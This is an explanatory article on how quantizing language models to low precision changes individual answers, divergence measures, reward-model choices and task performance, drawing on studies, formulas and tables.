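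Some developers also do the main phase of training in 4-bit arithmetic. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens of text. The best recipe came closer to matching 16-bit training than earlier 4-bit attempts at that scale. If more developers adopt this approach, fewer models will have a 16-bit original to compare with.

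### Who makes the copies

Quantized copies are common on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue (2026), counted 176,000 public models in the GGUF file format in May. People were adding about 9,200 a month in March and April, up from about 5,100 a month over the winter. The count includes some unquantized models, which GGUF files can also hold, but leaves out quantized models in other formats.

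Upload counts do not show how many people use quantized models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, and that many of these developers quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Their share also includes models they fine-tuned or built themselves, so it does not measure downloads of quantized copies alone. The average size of a downloaded model grew from 0.8 billion parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, which Hugging Face attributes largely to quantization and mixtures of experts. But the median was still only 0.4 billion, small enough to fit on most computers without quantization.

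Someone other than a model's developer can make the quantized copies. *QUASAR* (2026) compares several 4-bit builds of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The 16-bit original came from Qwen, the model family's developer at Alibaba. The software company Red Hat had made a GPTQ build, and four other accounts had uploaded one build each, one in AWQ, one in NVFP4 and two for llama.cpp.

Some developers publish quantized builds themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026) announces six models and 23 quantized builds, including versions for llama.cpp and for Apple computers. Qwen leaves most of this work to others. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54. For the other 28,477, somebody else chose the rounding method, the calibration texts and which parts to keep at higher precision.

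## Why do individual answers change when the average score does not?

Quantizing a model often barely changes its accuracy on standard tests, and people who quantize models usually cite this to defend the result. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, tested five models at several precisions and found that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points. But accuracy is an average, so many individual answers can change while it stays the same.

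Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced the word "flips" for such changes in compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmark tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 per cent of the original, yet up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the mildest scheme, GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused hardly any flips. The count leaves out answers that changed from one wrong option to another. Including those would have raised the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40 per cent.

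Suppose that, out of N questions, a build loses L answers that the original got right and gains G that the original got wrong. Then

flip rate = (L + G) / N

change in accuracy = (G − L) / N

*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracy figure but not in the flip rate.

### Why gains keep up with losses

When the average score stays the same, rounding has corrected about as many wrong answers as it has spoiled right ones, which is surprising because most models have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer also makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

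Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. Rounding shifts all the probabilities slightly, which can swap two options only if their probabilities were already close. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit build changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

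Wrong answers that change also become correct more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally likely. When a model ranks a wrong option first by a small margin, the right one may well rank second.

In the following invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 60 per cent right.

| | Original was right | Original was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 400 |
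| Share of answers that change | 4% | 12% |
| Answers that change | 24 | 48 |
| Changed answers that are now right | 0 | 24 |
| Changed answers that are now wrong | 24 | 24 |

The build loses 24 right answers and gains 24 others, so its accuracy is still 60 per cent even though 48 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Another 24 have changed from one wrong option to another, so 72 answers have changed in total.

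The number of right answers lost need not equal the number gained. If the original had got 900 questions right and the percentages were the same, the build would lose 36 right answers and gain only 6, and accuracy would fall by 3 points. In practice the percentages change too, because models usually have wider margins on easier tests. With the same 4-bit scheme, Dutta and colleagues counted flips in 8 to 16 per cent of answers on MMLU but only 3 to 6 per cent on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

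### Close calls

In the earlier four-weight example, rounding would have left the chosen word unchanged if its rival had scored 0.10 instead of 0.25.

Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification*, measured how much it matters how close a score is to the decision threshold in systems that check a person's claimed identity by voice. Such a system compares two recordings, computes a similarity score and accepts the claim if the score is above the threshold. The table shows how often a quantized version of the smaller of their two networks turned a right decision into a wrong one, grouped by how far the original network's score was from the threshold.

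| Distance from the threshold | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.01 | 20.4% | 21.4% | 23.9% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.14% | 0.37% | 3.35% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.0002% | 0.0006% | 0.016% |

Right next to the threshold, 4 bits were hardly better than 2, but the extra bits narrowed the band of scores in which flips were common. These builds had gone through quantization-aware training, so plain rounding might do worse.

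Quantization can change the gap between a model's scores for two answers without changing which answer it gives. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) examined LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 yes-or-no answers changed in the 4-bit build, although the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" had moved further than in the 8-bit build. A deployer who later chose a different cut-off for saying "yes" might find that more answers differ from the original model's.

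The margins also depend on what people ask. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested Laya, a small model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. They counted every change of option, right or wrong. On questions like those in its training data, rounding most of its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3 per cent of the answers. On 800 public benchmark questions unlike its training data, the same rounding changed 21.4 per cent. The median margin, measured here as a difference in log-probability, was 5.7 on the familiar questions and 0.7 on the unfamiliar ones.

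Off-label use can make a model more sensitive to quantization. Its margins may be smaller on an unfamiliar task, so rounding overturns more of its answers than a test on the original task would suggest. Accuracy may not reveal these changes. Of the 171 changed answers on the public benchmarks, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right and 71 were wrong both times, so accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. However, Laya got only 37 per cent of these questions right to begin with, so many of the overturned answers were probably little better than guesses.

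### Perplexity can hide the same changes

Developers also compare builds by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts an existing text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the T tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

Lower perplexity means better predictions. Because perplexity averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, a token that the quantized build predicts worse can cancel one that it predicts better. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.4 each, while the build gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Both pairs multiply to 0.16, so both models have a perplexity of 1/√0.16, or 2.5, even though the build has doubled one probability and halved the other.

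Dutta and colleagues plotted how quantization changed the log-probability of every token in a standard text. The quantized models' log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise added, and symmetric noise of any size leaves perplexity unchanged on average. The researchers present this as an analogy and don't claim that quantization works exactly this way, but it is enough to show that equal perplexity is weak evidence of equal behaviour.

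### Measuring the distance between two models

Accuracy and perplexity each score a model against a text or an answer key. To find out how far a build has moved from its original, one can compare their probabilities directly. Write p(v) for the probability that the original gives to token v as the next token, and q(v) for the build's. There are two common measures:

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

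total variation = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Both sums run over every token in the vocabulary, and studies usually report the average over many positions in a text. Both are zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it can't exceed 1. KL divergence has no upper limit and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

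| | Original | Build | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.014 | Changes |
| Clear favourite | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.026 | Stays the same |

Neither measure, then, determines whether the top token changes at a single position, but the connection is much closer over a whole text. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Some were quantized, and others had weights or layers removed or random noise added. At each position, the original and the copy read the same preceding text, so an early difference could not cause later ones. Felicio counted every position where the top token changed, whether or not either token was right.

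The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95 per cent of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average total variation of 0.04 can therefore be expected to change roughly 4 per cent of top tokens. Mathematically, total variation guarantees only an upper limit on the share of changed tokens, and that limit is several times higher. Felicio's explanation is that most compression methods shift a model's scores much as random noise would, and that random noise gives a ratio close to 1.

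### Why KL divergence needs a square root

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift in probability, while total variation grows in proportion to the shift. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and a quantized build moves 0.02 from one to the other, total variation is 0.02 and KL divergence is about 0.0008. If the build moves 0.04 instead, total variation doubles to 0.04, but KL divergence roughly quadruples to 0.0032.

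Suppose quantization shifts every token's score by an amount of typical size ε. The gap between the top two tokens' scores then shifts by an amount proportional to ε. A flip requires a shift larger than the gap, so if small gaps of every size are about equally common, the number of flips is proportional to ε. KL divergence is zero, its minimum, when ε is zero. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so KL divergence grows with ε² when ε is small. The number of flips is therefore proportional to the square root of KL divergence.

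The share of changed tokens is roughly proportional to the square root of KL divergence, so a reader who looks only at the divergence will overestimate an improvement. In Felicio's tests of Gemma 3, quantization-aware training reduced KL divergence to between 0.29 and 0.57 times its level with rounding after training. The share of changed tokens fell only to between 0.55 and 0.77 times its level, close to the square roots of those figures. The relation holds up to about 0.25 nats, which covers most of the 4-bit builds in the study, but fails at 2 bits, where nearly every top token changed.

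To estimate the share of tokens that changed, the square root of the KL divergence must be multiplied by a factor that varied about fourfold between combinations of model and text, from 0.130 to 0.565. An average KL divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 per cent of tokens had changed.

Most of this variation arises because reports give KL divergence already averaged over tokens, so the square root is taken after averaging. Two texts of 100 tokens can both average 0.01 even if every token in the first has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in the second four tokens have 0.25 each and the rest have none. Taking the square root for each token before averaging gives 0.1 for the first text and 0.02 for the second, so the second should have about a fifth as many flips. Ordinary prose is closer to the first text. School mathematics problems resemble the second, because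 a model is nearly certain of most tokens in a worked solution and a few tokens carry most of the divergence.

KL divergence is still a sound way to rank copies of the same model on the same text. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 per cent. When the model and text were the same, the copy with more flips had the lower (better) KL divergence in only 0.2 per cent of pairs. When the models and texts differed, this happened in 10.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 1.3 per cent when total variation was used instead.

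The main test of whether these results carry over used computer code. Before generating a set of Python solutions, Felicio wrote down predictions for eight of the models. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, but each of three predictions about KL divergence failed for at least half of the models. In a later test of three models from outside the study, the ratio on code fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and slightly below 1 for Granite, so total variation overstated the number of flips for both.

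Khan and Tiwari found a larger departure with Laya. The median ratio was 0.92 for rounded weights, but 1.75 on the unfamiliar benchmark questions across all their compression methods. Total variation therefore predicts flips well for language models on ordinary text, but less reliably elsewhere.

A small share of changed tokens can also affect a large share of replies. If 1 per cent of top tokens change, and the changes are independent, a 200-token reply has only a 13 per cent chance of containing no changed tokens (0.99^200). Felicio found that changes tend to cluster, so the real chance of an unchanged reply is higher. Many changes are also harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

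### A fault in the usual software

Very small KL values also call for caution because many people compute them with F.kl_div, a function in the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch that can give wrong results. Yang, Tang and colleagues found this in November (*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, 2026).

The researchers compared the original 16-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with almost identical 8-bit builds. The function's average KL divergence was 19.0 per cent too low for a GPTQ build and 4.4 per cent too low for a round-to-nearest build. It gave negative values, which a true KL divergence cannot have, for 30.2 and 12.3 per cent of tokens respectively. With the default averaging, the result was too small for the 16-bit format, so the function returned exactly 0.

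The cause is rounding, this time in the measurement. Some terms in the KL formula are positive and others negative, and when two models are very similar, the terms almost cancel. Their sum can then be smaller than the rounding errors in the terms. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the computer stores probabilities of 0.6001 and 0.6003 as the same number.

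PyTorch users have reported negative values since 2019, and the standard advice has been to replace them with zero. This removes the negative values but leaves positive values that are also wrong. Making the function more precise doesn't fix the problem either, because the probabilities have already lost digits before they reach it. With a more precise function, the errors for the two builds became 16.5 and 4.4 per cent in the other direction. Yang and colleagues recommend computing the divergence from the logits, the scores that a model produces before it converts them into probabilities. Their version matched a high-precision reference on every token.

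The fault matters most to someone choosing between two very good builds. If their true KL values were 0.0010 and 0.0009, errors of −19.0 and −4.4 per cent would change these to 0.00081 and 0.00086 and reverse the ranking. The fault matters less for coarse builds, whose divergence is much larger than the rounding errors.

### When another system acts on the choice

A reward model scores responses written by another model. Developers use the scores to train chatbots, filter training data, or pick the best of several responses. Because a reward model has to score many responses, it is an obvious candidate for quantization.

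Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *THE VULNERABILITY WINDOW*, tested eight reward models with 4-bit quantization on 2,985 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair was known to be better. A 1-billion-parameter model judged 88.41 per cent of the pairs correctly before quantization and 88.38 per cent after it was converted to NF4, a common 4-bit format. Quantization changed 119 of its decisions (3.99 per cent), but the score barely moved because 60 decisions went from right to wrong and 59 went from wrong to right. These were about 2 per cent of the decisions that had been right and 17 per cent of those that had been wrong.

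The changes in individual answers did not always cancel out. Plain rounding of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, turned 258 right decisions wrong and 110 wrong decisions right, and accuracy fell by 5 points. Across the models and quantization methods, between 1.1 and 12.3 per cent of decisions flipped, and the largest models had the fewest flips.

To explain the difference in size, Shewale and colleagues treat quantization as random noise added to the margin m, the difference between the two responses' scores. If σ is the typical size of the noise, then

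chance of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50 per cent at a margin of zero, 16 per cent at a margin of σ and 2 per cent at 2σ. Between 89 and 100 per cent of all flips did occur at margins below 2σ. With NF4, the share of decisions in that range fell from 24.9 per cent in the smallest model to 7.0 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter one. The formula is only a rough guide. It predicted too many flips for every reward model, and far too few for one chatbot that the researchers used as a judge.

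For each of 1,000 mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter model and its NF4 build each chose the best of 64 candidate solutions. Their choices differed on 50.3 per cent of the problems, or 34.5 per cent after excluding ties for first place. Reversing the order of a few per cent of pairs can change this many choices because other candidates often score almost as high as the best one.

Most of the different solutions still led to the same answer. The final answers differed on only 4.5 per cent of problems, and the data could not show whether either version chose correct answers more often. The pattern held for five other combinations of model and quantization method, where selections changed five to eight times as often as answers. This is reassuring for mathematics, where many solutions end in the same number, but less so for an essay or a piece of advice, where choosing a different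 candidate gives the user a different text.

Flips did more harm when some of the candidate solutions were meant to mislead. The researchers gave the reward models problems with one correct solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. Plain 4-bit rounding caused the smallest model to be fooled 10.48 per cent of the time, up from 5.87 per cent. NF4 also did more harm than good in that model family, but it made another family harder to fool. Whether flips help or hurt therefore has to be measured for each build.

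### Are flips harmless if accuracy holds?

For some uses, it hardly matters which answers a build gets right, as long as it gets as many right as the original. A company that sorts a million old photographs by subject loses nothing if its new build sorts 5 per cent of them differently but makes the same number of mistakes. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be sufficient when the task closely resembles the test. When the average score stays the same, half of the flips correct the original's mistakes.

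Some answers can change without any quantization. Khan and Tiwari cite a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland in which restarting or changing the software, or grouping the inputs differently, altered up to 0.92 per cent of two models' decisions. In Khan and Tiwari's own tests on a single machine, rerunning the unquantized model with the inputs grouped differently changed none of 2,294 answers.

The number of flips does not measure damage either. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. On school mathematics problems, both changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

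The argument for ignoring flips is weaker when the task differs from the test. Dutta and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and its 4-bit versions two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 graded the replies out of ten. The original scored 7.43 and the 4-bit versions scored between 6.80 and 7.02, although their accuracy on most benchmarks had hardly changed. This is suggestive, but the grader was also a model, and some quantized versions of the smaller models scored higher than their originals.

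Unchanged accuracy is also less reassuring when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a quantized model misses 24 cases that the original caught and corrects 24 of the original's false alarms. Its accuracy is the same, but if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the new misses add 216 units of harm, while the corrections remove only 24. Equal accuracy can also hide changes in answers that favour one social group over another.

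If a bank replaces its loan model with a quantized build that corrects 24 of the original's wrong decisions but makes 24 new errors, the average score stays the same. However, 24 applicants whom the original would have judged correctly now get the wrong decision, and the benefit goes to other people. If one branch uses the new build while another still uses the original, two applicants with identical files may get different answers, and neither branch could give a reason related to the applicants.

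If a reviewer reruns an appealed case on a different build, the result may change, and the reviewer can't tell from that alone whether the first decision was a mistake. Borderline cases flip most easily, and the people in them may well be the most likely to appeal. To reproduce the original decision, the bank has to know which build made it and still have a copy of that build.

An auditor who has examined 200 of the original model's decisions one by one is in a similar position. The quantized build may have the same overall error rate, but the auditor's list of wrong decisions does not carry over to it. Felicio mentions two technical uses with the same requirement: systems that store old outputs for reuse, and tests that compare a new version of a model with the previous one. For these uses, the relevant figure is the number of changed decisions.

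A deployer can limit the risk from flipped answers by sending uncertain cases to a person. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, an average of 23.4 per cent of answers flipped in the fifth of cases where the original model was least confident, compared with 2.6 per cent in the fifth where it was most confident. But this approach depends on most cases being clear. Only 4 per cent of the familiar questions had a margin below 1, meaning that the first choice was less than 2.7 times as likely as the second. Among the unfamiliar questions, 59 per cent had a margin that small, so a person would have had to review more than half of them.

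## How much ability is lost, and on which tasks?

A quantized build gets fewer answers right than its original when more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The size of the loss depends heavily on the task, and also on the precision, the size of the model and the rounding method.

### From 8 bits to 2

At 8 bits, losses are usually too small to matter. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Versions with weights and activations in 8-bit floating point scored about the same as the originals. Rounding both to 8-bit integers lowered scores by 1 to 3 per cent on a typical task, and rounding only the weights to 4 bits lowered them about as much. On a set of difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, the 4-bit versions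 kept between 96 and 99 per cent of the originals' average score, and the smallest model lost the most.

Losses grow quickly below 4 bits. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and averaged their scores on five tests in mathematics, science and programming. With 4-bit weights, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 1.4 points and one with 32 billion lost 0.8. With 3-bit weights, the smaller model lost more than 10 points and the larger one lost about 3.

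Two studies from June 2026 looked at how such models fail. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on 3 and 4 bits, while *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) went down to 2. The table gives selected scores out of 100. All builds below 8 bits have 16-bit activations.

| Bits | Model | Task | Original | Build | Source |
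|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-70B | Short programs (HumanEval) | 79.7 | 80.0 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| 4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Short programs (HumanEval) | 67.3 | 67.1 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| 4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Long inputs (RULER) | 82.8 | 81.1 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| 4 | Llama-3.3-70B | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 70.8 | 70.1 | Helcig and colleagues |
| 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.4 | 94.8 | Liu and colleagues |
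| 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 54.9 | 41.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 85.6 | 47.0 | Lotfi and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-32B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.8 | 93.3 | Alimaskina and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-32B | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 93.0 | 65.0 | Alimaskina and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.4 | 17.2 | Alimaskina and colleagues |

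The 2-bit results come from GPTQ alone. The *GSQ* method did less damage to Kimi-K2.5 in mathematics and coding, but that model is far larger than either Qwen3 model.

### What makes a loss larger

Quantized models tend to lose more ability on harder tasks. When Liu and colleagues rounded the weights, activations and cache of the 32-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, it lost nothing on GSM8K, 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 4.2 points (five of 120 answers) on AIME, a demanding competition for American school students. Narrower margins probably explain part of this. Hard problems also take more steps, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

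The rounding method can matter as much as the number of bits. The 3-bit build that lost 14 points on LiveCodeBench used GPTQ, while an AWQ build of the same model lost 3. But in Lotfi and colleagues' tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AWQ scored 47.0 on MATH-500 and GPTQ scored 71.6. AWQ also scored lower on HumanEval with the 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B, at 63.0 compared with 67.1 for GPTQ. Kurtić and colleagues attribute GPTQ's good results in their tests partly to better calibration texts and a better way of choosing the scale, so differences between methods may actually be due to the settings used.

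Some combinations of model and quantization method fail outright. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one way of storing the key-value cache at 4 bits lowered the average score by 1.7 points, while another cut it from 63.3 to 6.3. Liu and colleagues traced the failure to a few huge values in the layers that fill the cache.

How a model was trained may also affect how much ability it loses. After 3-bit rounding, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), lost 15 points on the AIME problems. A model of the same size that had learned from another model's worked answers lost 10. This is only one pair of models, and Liu and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because reinforcement learning produces more specialised and fragile skills.

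When memory is limited, a heavily rounded model can still be a better choice than a smaller unrounded one. A 3-bit model with 32 billion parameters takes up about as much memory as a 16-bit model with 7 billion, and it scored around 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

### Is 4-bit "nearly lossless"?

Researchers and publishers of quantized models often call 4-bit builds nearly lossless. This is mostly true for models with about 30 billion parameters or more, if only the weights are rounded and the task is to answer a self-contained question. In Helcig and colleagues' tests, 4-bit builds of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.1 and 99.8 per cent of the original models' scores. The official 4-bit build of Qwen3.5-27B kept 99.9 per cent, although it leaves some layers at 16 bits.

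The claim is less reliable for small models. A 4-bit build of Qwen3-8B kept 97.6 per cent of the original's average score, and nearly all of the loss came from one test. Its score on MMLU exam questions answered with written-out reasoning fell from 71.2 to 60.0, while its other six scores stayed within two points of the original's. Another build, which gave sensitive layers more bits and averaged 4.7 bits per weight, scored 71.9 on that test. The smallest reasoning model that Kurtić and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 93.5 per cent of its score at 4 bits.

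The claim is wrong more often when the activations and the cache are also quantized to 4 bits. With the best method, the 32-billion-parameter model then lost 2.3 points, and the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters lost more than 10. With plain MXFP4, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 12 points.

Kurtić and colleagues tested long inputs with RULER, a benchmark in which models find, trace and combine information in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The 4-bit builds of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models kept 98 to 99 per cent of their scores. This is encouraging, but the scores are averaged over all lengths, which could hide a larger loss on the longest texts. The cache also stayed at 16 bits, so the results don't cover the effect of quantizing it.

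### Texts that are hard for every method

If quantization makes a model much worse at predicting a particular text, a different rounding method may not help. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse 3- and 4-bit builds of four models predicted each of 10,000 English web documents than the originals did. Across 50 pairs of builds made from the same original with different methods or precisions, the correlation between the errors averaged 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step. The correlation was weaker for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.66. On average, about two-thirds of the worst tenth of documents for one build were also in the worst tenth for another, compared with a tenth by chance.

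Chang and colleagues trace this to the original model. For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Before a layer uses the list, a step called RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) and multiplies each position by a fixed weight. A few positions often hold very large values, and their RMSNorm weights tend to be small.

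Suppose one text produces the list (2, 2, 2, 20) and another produces (2, 2, 2, 4), and the RMSNorm weights are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1. RMSNorm turns the lists into about (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.76, 0.76, 0.76, 0.15). The second list started much smaller than the first but is now more than three times as large. The layer then multiplies these numbers by its rounded weights, and larger inputs magnify the rounding errors. This happens in every layer, so texts without large outliers end up with the largest errors.

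The measurements fit this account. In 3-bit builds, the error tended to be smaller when the list in the last layer was larger, with an average correlation between −0.66 and −0.80, depending on the model. Returning the later layers' weights to 16 bits helped only a little, which suggests that much of the error had built up before those layers. Copying in the original model's values for the output of the "gate", the part inside the layers that controls what passes through, helped a great deal.

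Rounding did somewhat less damage to unusual web texts and to questions about obscure people and things than to common ones, so rarity did not explain the errors. This was a surprise, because earlier work cited by Chang and colleagues had found that compression does most harm to uncommon inputs (Ahia and colleagues' 2021 study of translation for languages with little data, and a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues). The findings need not conflict, since an obscure subject in English differs from a less common language. Kurtić and colleagues did not fully examine multilingual tasks, and they warn that losses could vary considerably between languages. A good English score is therefore weak evidence that a quantized model will answer questions well in Thai.

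### Does more training make a model harder to quantize?

Developers train small models on ever more text, and some researchers think this makes the models less tolerant of rounding. Two studies from 2024 (Kumar et al.; Ouyang et al.) fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a result from a model's size and the amount of training data. Both concluded that rounding does more damage as the amount of training text grows relative to the model's size. If they are right, 4-bit builds will lose more ability with each generation of models.

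Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute much of this effect to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. The researchers quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of open models, including the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. After an early rise, the damage from quantizing SmolLM3 stayed fairly level for about ten trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the rate fell.

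They also trained their own models. Quantization damaged a 160-million-parameter model about equally whether it had been trained on roughly 10 or 100 billion tokens, provided that the learning rate stayed constant for most of the run and fell at the end. When they used Kumar and colleagues' schedule, in which the rate falls gradually over the whole run, the damage grew with the amount of training data.

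This is good evidence that the earlier studies mixed up two causes, but it doesn't rule out an effect of data. Damage still rose slightly while the learning rate was constant, and in a 70-million-parameter model it grew with more data under both schedules, though more slowly under the new one. These models are also very small by current standards. Developers can't simply keep the learning rate high, because lowering it improves the model at the end of training. A more practical remedy may be to average the weights of several versions of a model, which reduced the damage in both SmolLM3 and the OLMo 2 models.

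Later training also affects how much ability a model loses to quantization. For SmolLM3, extra training on long texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, while training on reasoning increased it. Two models built on the same base can therefore lose different amounts of ability, and the amount of training data doesn't show which will lose more.

### A KL threshold for accuracy

Running every benchmark on every build takes a lot of computation, so it would help to have a single threshold below which a model keeps its accuracy. Helcig and colleagues looked for one by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models. They measured each model's KL divergence from its original and its accuracy in reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and finding facts in long texts. All six kept their accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, mathematics and code were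 among the more sensitive tasks, and finding facts was the least sensitive.

Random noise only approximates rounding, and the same paper's figures for real builds suggest that 0.01 is a cautious limit. A 4-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B had a KL divergence of 0.024 and kept 99.9 per cent of its score. A 4-bit build of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, made with the same method, had a lower KL divergence (0.017) but kept only 97.9 per cent of its score.

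Helcig and colleagues describe how to set a KL divergence limit for each model. When KL divergence is small, the loss of accuracy is roughly proportional to it, so testing one build is enough to estimate the ratio. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 2.1 per cent at 0.017, so a limit of about 0.008 would keep its loss to roughly 1 per cent. Such a limit applies only to the kinds of test used to set it. It also depends on how one computes KL divergence. Helcig and colleagues used the ten most likely tokens at each position.

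### Do small losses build up over long tasks?

If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 61 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it succeeds in 36 per cent. A benchmark of single questions would show a difference of one percentage point.

Helcig and colleagues concluded that quantization errors don't compound, because a quantized build's top choices differed from the original's about as often late in a text as early on. This is weak evidence, mainly because the build read the original's text rather than its own, as in Felicio's tests, so its early mistakes couldn't cause later ones. The test also used only 15 prompts, replies of at most 512 tokens, and a build with 5.7 bits per weight.

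Mistakes build up at low precision when reasoning models work from their own text. On MATH-500, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model in Lotfi and colleagues' study got 72 of 500 problems wrong. In 19 of these, it had reached the right answer in its working and then abandoned it. The 3-bit AWQ version got 265 wrong, 139 of them in this way, and its working was 4.5 times as long. It differed most from the original at words that start a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and at points where the original's predictions were uncertain. Making 50 such words less likely reduced the number of abandoned right answers by up to 58 per cent.

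Quantized models can also lose their speed advantage when their reasoning gets longer. Alimaskina and colleagues found that 2-bit models often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. In tests where this made the output unstable but still partly useful, the average length of the reasoning grew from about 1,800 to 12,200 tokens, and the 2-bit models took more than four times as long as the originals. Tests that cap the output at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens understate the slowdown because they cut the repetition short. The increase in length is much smaller at 4 bits. Helcig and colleagues measured 2.9 per cent more reasoning tokens for Qwen3-8B on school mathematics, with no loss of accuracy.

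Agents, models that act in steps by calling tools such as a database or a program that runs code, face the same risk. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Dong and colleagues tested compressed models on twelve agent tasks. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered performance by 1 to 3 per cent in planning workflows and using tools, but by 10 to 15 per cent in real-world applications.

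In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four coding models 115 competition problems, three times each, and let them run and revise their programs. None of the 4-bit builds did significantly worse than its original. But the largest model's successes fell from 48 to 37 out of 345 attempts with AWQ, so the test may have been too small to confirm a real loss. The smallest model solved 27 problems before quantization, 17 of them without running any code. Its AWQ build solved a similar number, 25, but only after running code each time, so it would probably have done far worse without that option.

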